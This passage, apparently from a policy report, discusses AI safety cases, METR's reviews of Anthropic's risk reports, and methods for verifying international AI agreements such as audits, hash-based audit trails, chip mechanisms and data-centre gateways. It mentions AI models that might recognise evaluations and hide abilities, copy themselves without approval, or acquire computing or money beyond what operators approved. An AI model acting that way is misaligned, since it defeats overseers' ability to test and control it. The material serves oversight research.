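The frameworks have affected releases. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. The companies treated missing proof of safety as a reason to act, as the IDAIS signatories had wanted, but did not withhold the models. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could still get past models' defences about half the time.

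A company can also rewrite its own framework. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. By the standard of the Venice statement, this was a serious loss because the old commitment specified what would happen if the proof of safety failed.

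In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI followed their risk framework with a technical report that assessed 18 models against the framework's early-warning indicators and red lines. AI Frontiers considers this a significant step but finds Chinese work on such evaluations far less mature than American and British work. The framework is a guideline that companies can ignore. By July 2025, 22 Chinese companies had signed separate voluntary commitments that include safety testing, but Concordia AI describes their published accounts of their practices as relatively generic.

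Binding law requires less than the Venice signatories wanted. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Under the accompanying code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. This report is fairly close to a safety case, but the developer does not have to wait for approval. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them for breaking it, but each company writes its own framework.

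### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, shows how far a leading developer has got with this kind of argument. It follows a 2025 pilot that Anthropic wrote as practice for possible future obligations under its own policy. Anthropic bases its conclusion about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, on eight numbered claims. Two of these are that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely. The format is close to a safety case, but the main claims use phrases such as "somewhat likely", which are harder to combine than numbers. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

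Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment of its models was low as of July 2026.

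However, they based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In Clymer's terms, the argument from incapability still held, but the arguments from control and trustworthiness were not yet strong enough to replace it. A more capable model could therefore leave Anthropic without a convincing safety case.

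In May, METR (2026) found a similar gap between conclusion and evidence. It agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Part of that evidence was a small staff survey in which the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A regulator deciding at the time of release would not have had all of this evidence.

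Early-warning thresholds have proved contentious too. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. Under the Venice framework, whether a model has crossed an early-warning threshold could determine whether independent experts can approve or reject its safety case.

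Outside reviewers are getting better access. In October, the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) that Anthropic had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that Anthropic had no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. This comes close to the audits that the Venice signatories described. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also admitted outsiders. METR assessed misalignment risks from AI agents inside these three companies and Anthropic for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

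Readers outside the company still see much less than the auditors. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and indicate what was missing, but other scientists cannot check much of the reasoning. Under the Venice standard, a safety case had to convince "the scientific community", which is hard to do with evidence that only a few people may read.

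### Can anyone write a high-confidence case?

METR's findings support the objection that the Venice signatories asked for something nobody can yet produce. Cotra makes a similar argument about verification and audits in general. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make structured claims that outsiders could confirm or refute. Cotra considers third-party checks valuable but worries that people are discussing them before the underlying science exists. Without that science, a legal duty to submit safety cases might produce long documents that no regulator knows how to judge.

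Russell would say that a developer without a convincing case should wait, because the burden of proof is on the developer. This rule would give companies a strong reason to pay for the missing science. But nobody knows how long the wait would last, and cautious reviewers would hold back some harmless models along with the dangerous ones. These drawbacks may be smaller if developers can make models safer without making them less useful. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua, Dong sees signs of this in recent research.

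Competition is the larger obstacle. According to Calvin's list of complaints, Anthropic responded to the White House accord of September 2026 by saying that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei later conceded that the company could have handled this better, but the incentive is real, because a developer that expects its rivals to continue has little reason to accept a long delay. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after the misalignment incidents of 2026, so delay is possible. But the companies slowed down by choice and can speed up again whenever they like. A rule that bound all frontier developers would remove some of this pressure, which is a good argument for the legal compact that the London signatories proposed.

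The case for delay is strongest when a mistake cannot be undone, as with releasing open weights, and when a model has become too capable for its developer to argue that it is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. The case is weaker for a restricted release that the developer can monitor and withdraw. But a rule on release would not cover internal use, such as the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Calvin points out that Anthropic's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment either. The Ditchley and Venice signatories also wanted developers to justify the systems they were still training.

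## Independent research on verification

Verification means checking what a developer or state claims about its AI without relying on its word. Without verification, a safety case is of little use to a regulator, and few states will limit their own AI because they cannot know whether their rivals are doing the same. The IDAIS signatories took up the subject gradually, beginning with a call for funding.

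### From a spending target to verifiable red lines

The Ditchley signatories, in the text that CHAI published, called on leading AI developers to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The IDAIS signatories in Beijing repeated the target. Neither group defined safety research. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could probably count that work as either safety research or product development. Nobody outside the company could tell whether it had met the target without a definition and access to its accounts.

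In Venice, the IDAIS signatories dropped the figure of one third and made verification a separate research programme. They proposed Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. The funds would pay for basic safety research and for secure methods of checking claims without exposing trade secrets. International teams would develop these methods and try to break them. The text is inconsistent about who should pay. One passage lists governments and philanthropists, to keep the research independent, while another adds corporations.

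No fund of this kind appears to exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still listed research funding among the field's unmet needs and suggested AI safety institutes, philanthropists and the American defence research agency DARPA as sources. Some public money has arrived piecemeal. ARIA, a British government agency for high-risk research, commissioned a 2025 report on verification hardware, according to the reference list of *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). The Venice signatories had much larger sums in mind. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a scientific meeting in May, AI investment this year is on course to exceed the GDP of a top-30 economy. Much of that goes into data centres, not research, but even a small fraction of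 the rest would be far more than verification receives now.

The Shanghai signatories called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on what AI must never do, according to the organisers' summary on the page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Concordia AI describes these red lines as "behavioral", which suggests that they concern what a system does more than what it can do.

In the text on Tsinghua AIR's website, the London signatories did not mention verification between states. This fits their focus on criminals and terrorists, whom the American and Chinese governments both want to stop. But a government that delays its companies' releases would still want to know whether its rival does the same.

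### What makes a red line verifiable

An inspector can verify compliance with a red line if crossing it is an observable behaviour, the parties have agreed on a test beforehand, and the tester has access to the right model.

The Beijing red line on replication comes fairly close to being one that inspectors could check consistently. Testers could place a model in a sealed network, with its weights on one machine and an empty second machine within reach, and see whether a working copy starts up on the second machine without anyone's approval. The parties would first have to settle the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed, but two inspectors watching the same test would then nearly always agree on the result.

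Inspectors might never agree on whether a system had "unduly" increased its power. Suppose an agent with a deadline rents extra computing capacity on its operator's account. Two inspectors reading the same log could disagree about whether this was initiative or a breach. States could replace this red line with a narrower rule, such as one that forbids an agent to obtain money, passwords or computing capacity beyond a list its operator has approved. Inspectors could check this against records. But rules that are easier to verify often cover less of the danger, and this one would miss a system that gains influence by persuading people.

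Even the replication test is better at proving a breach than at ruling one out. A working copy is proof, but if no copy appears, the model may lack the ability, the testers may have prompted it badly, or it may have detected the test and hidden the ability. The result also applies only to the model tested, so the testers have to confirm that the developer is running the same one, which they could do by comparing hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string.

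The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) covers red lines on harmful uses of AI by people as well as on harmful autonomous behaviour. A test can show how much a model would help someone design a weapon, but finding out whether anyone is using it for that purpose requires monitoring after release.

### Checking a developer and checking a state

The Venice signatories want verification methods that can first be used to check a developer's evaluation results and to check whether the safeguards in its safety case are in place. They suggest that states could later use similar methods to check each other's claims, including claims of compliance with safety assurance frameworks and declarations of significant training runs.

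The second task is much harder. A foreign inspector can't fine a company or search its offices, as a national regulator can, and the host government may build a secret data centre or order companies to lie. The host also has good reason to be wary of inspectors, who could steal a model's weights. Baker and colleagues say inspectors must check that declared uses of computing power are what the operator claims and comply with the rules, that known data centres are not running anything undeclared, and that no one has a hidden data centre.

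The signatories named independent audits, software audit trails and mechanisms on AI chips as possible routes.

An audit can check more than other verification methods can. Auditors can repeat a developer's tests, confirm whether the promised monitoring is switched on, and question staff about inconsistencies. They also see more sensitive information than other methods reveal, including unreleased capabilities and security weaknesses, so a state would hesitate to admit foreign auditors. A dishonest developer could show them a safer model than the one it uses, or keep embarrassing records elsewhere. Visits at short notice make this harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that, given enough political will, physical inspection can often substitute for technical methods that do not work yet.

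An audit trail lets the inspector learn what happened between visits. Dong describes tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. The operator can keep these records and give the inspector only their hashes. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data for a check in a secure facility. The inspector learns the result of the check without reading the data.

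Random checks work well even when there are billions of records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 3,200 checks, which have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreports one record in a thousand. The weakness is that an operator can leave work out of the records, and a hash can't reveal the omission. It shows only that nobody has changed a record since the operator made it.

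Mechanisms on chips are meant to close this gap by recording computation where it happens. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second "guarantee processor", which would sign statements about the chip's work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what such a device could verify, including the amount of computing and the training data, identified by hashes. The device could also confirm that certain operations did not take place, and the inspector would see only the signed statement.

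An attacker could open the enclosure, plant a flaw in the design or at the factory, or use older chips that have no such device. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that, for verification alone, the enclosure only has to show that someone has opened it. To guarantee how a chip will behave in future, the device must also be able to disable the chip before an attacker bypasses it. States may find a device that can disable chips much harder to accept, because a rival that gained control of the mechanism could switch off their data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

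### A declared training run

Suppose a state declares that one of its companies will train a model with 10^26 operations on 10,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, and the company expects to use 40% of that capacity on average. All these figures are illustrative.

Together the chips perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 useful operations per second. Dividing 10^26 by this rate gives 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. With 100,000 chips and the same utilisation, the run would take about 29 days.

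An inspector who wants to confirm the total has to confirm four quantities, because the total is their product.

| Quantity | Declared | How to check it | If the declaration is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 10,000 | Count them and compare serial numbers with production records | 12,000 chips would perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations |
| Speed of each chip | 10^15 per second | Identify the chip model and the number format it uses | A less precise format at twice the speed would double the total |
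| Utilisation | 40% | Measure power use, rerun samples of the work | At 50%, the total would be 1.25 × 10^26 |
| Duration | 289 days | Monitor the site continuously | 30 more days would add about 10% |

If the operator understates each of the four quantities by 10%, the errors multiply, and the declaration covers about 66% (0.9^4) of the real total. Utilisation is probably the hardest of the four to check, because it depends on how well the company's engineers have written their software. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation for a given workload as an open research problem.

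A correct total shows how much computing went into the model, but not whether the model is safe, for example whether it can copy itself or deceive its examiners. To judge that, the inspector needs to test the model and needs evidence that the tested model came from the declared training run.

### How far the research has got

The proposal by Baker and colleagues has six layers. One relies on security features inside AI chips. Two use external devices: network taps, which record data passing between chips, and sensors, which measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The researchers intend each layer to verify compliance by itself, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

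The researchers assume that the rules apply only to projects using thousands of high-end chips for several months, and that the state under inspection is determined to hide violations. The verification layers that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group of conspirators. The researchers expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Inspectors still need ways to check that a finished chip matches its published design, and to detect code or data designed to mislead them when they rerun a computation.

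A 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which Robert Trager directs, also deals with verification. Cankaya and colleagues highlight its idea of "digital perimeters", which would commit an operator to a fixed record of the traffic in and out of a computing cluster. The Oxford proposal combines devices with physical access. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and say the Oxford one includes on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, inspections on demand and the tracking of chips from the factory.

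Cankaya and colleagues specified a gateway device for the perimeter. All traffic between a data centre and the outside world would pass through it. The device would hash the contents for the inspector and overwrite the spare fields and timing patterns in which an operator could hide a message. Optical splitters would let both sides watch the same signals, so neither would have to trust a processor the other had supplied. The researchers estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months with comparatively little material.

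The design assumes that inspectors already monitor the building and that no cable or radio link bypasses the gateway. It would make it very difficult to get the results of a secret training run out unnoticed, but it would not stop the run itself. Cankaya and colleagues leave to others the problems of repeating a model's computations exactly enough to compare them with the record and of finding undeclared data centres.

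Other researchers have begun to take measurements on real hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) reports recordings of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip draws during training, ordinary use of a model and work unrelated to AI. In some recordings, the researchers hid bursts of training inside work that the operator would have declared as serving users. This is the right kind of test because an operator who wanted to cheat would do much the same. But a test rig with a single chip is very different from a data centre with 100,000 chips and an operator who can adjust the software to disguise its power use.

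Chip-based mechanisms are less mature. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still described the guarantee processor and its enclosure as conceptual. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no prototype exists for the more ambitious idea of requiring several parties to approve a training run cryptographically before it can start.

Hidden data centres may be the most serious gap. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a strict inspection regime could control the chips it knows about, because inspectors can cut the power as a last resort. They also think states could track new chips, since few companies make the essential parts. Finding existing chips is harder. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, and it located the facilities that house 15% of the total. It looked only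 for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could certainly do better. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, and even 100,000 would be ten times as many as in the example above.

Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but they may miss smaller ones. The 10,000-chip cluster in the example is therefore at the limit of detection. If better algorithms made it possible to train an equally capable model with 10^25 operations, 1,000 chips could do it in the same 289 days on about one megawatt. Each such improvement would make a treaty with a fixed computing threshold harder to enforce, and lowering the threshold would mean searching for smaller data centres.

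### Does arms control carry over?

The IDAIS signatories in Beijing wrote that coordination between scientists and governments had helped avert a thermonuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, which gave them hope. The Venice signatories wrote more generally that trusted verification methods had allowed states to commit to specific agreements despite geopolitical tension and could do so again.

The strongest parallels to AI verification involve physical objects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that the START I treaty on nuclear arms led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Inspection on the scale AI would require therefore has precedent. The draft's commentary also says that intelligence agencies probably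 already know where the large AI data centres are.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) discusses a less encouraging precedent, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked like it. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons because their warheads differed. The paper argues that AI has no comparable measurement. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

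*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) contrasts such doubts with a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, who later led the work on the six layers. Baker argued that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if states focused on chips and developed the methods in advance. The two positions are largely compatible. Inspectors can count chips much as they counted missiles, but a red line on deception depends on what a model would do when nobody is testing it, and no instrument measures that. Dong adds that developers update their models rapidly, so a certificate could be outdated soon after an inspector signs it.

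Each side also distrusts the other's idea of a fair test. According to Dong, the Chinese government sees an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests. He argues that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have also served to control access to markets. The US government is little reassured by a safety pledge that no outsider has checked. In an interview that Cankaya and colleagues cite, US Vice-President JD Vance doubted that China would stop developing AI if the United States paused.

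The distrust extends to AI products. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. China's national vulnerability database described what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned the model internally. Neither government is likely to accept a monitoring device built by the other. This makes designs that do not require a jointly trusted processor, such as the gateway, more attractive than their early stage of development might suggest.

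Verification could also benefit both the United States and China. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States could replace some of its blanket export bans with checks on how buyers use their chips. American companies would sell more, and Chinese buyers might regain access to hardware, although Beijing would have to tolerate the checks.

Xiao proposes a joint technical working group and sees room for agreement on evaluation methods. The group could begin with models whose weights anyone can download. American and Chinese testers could run the same tests on identical copies and compare results, without asking a company for access or revealing any secrets. That would not settle Beijing's complaint about closed American models, but the two sides would learn whether they disagree about the tests or only about who runs them.
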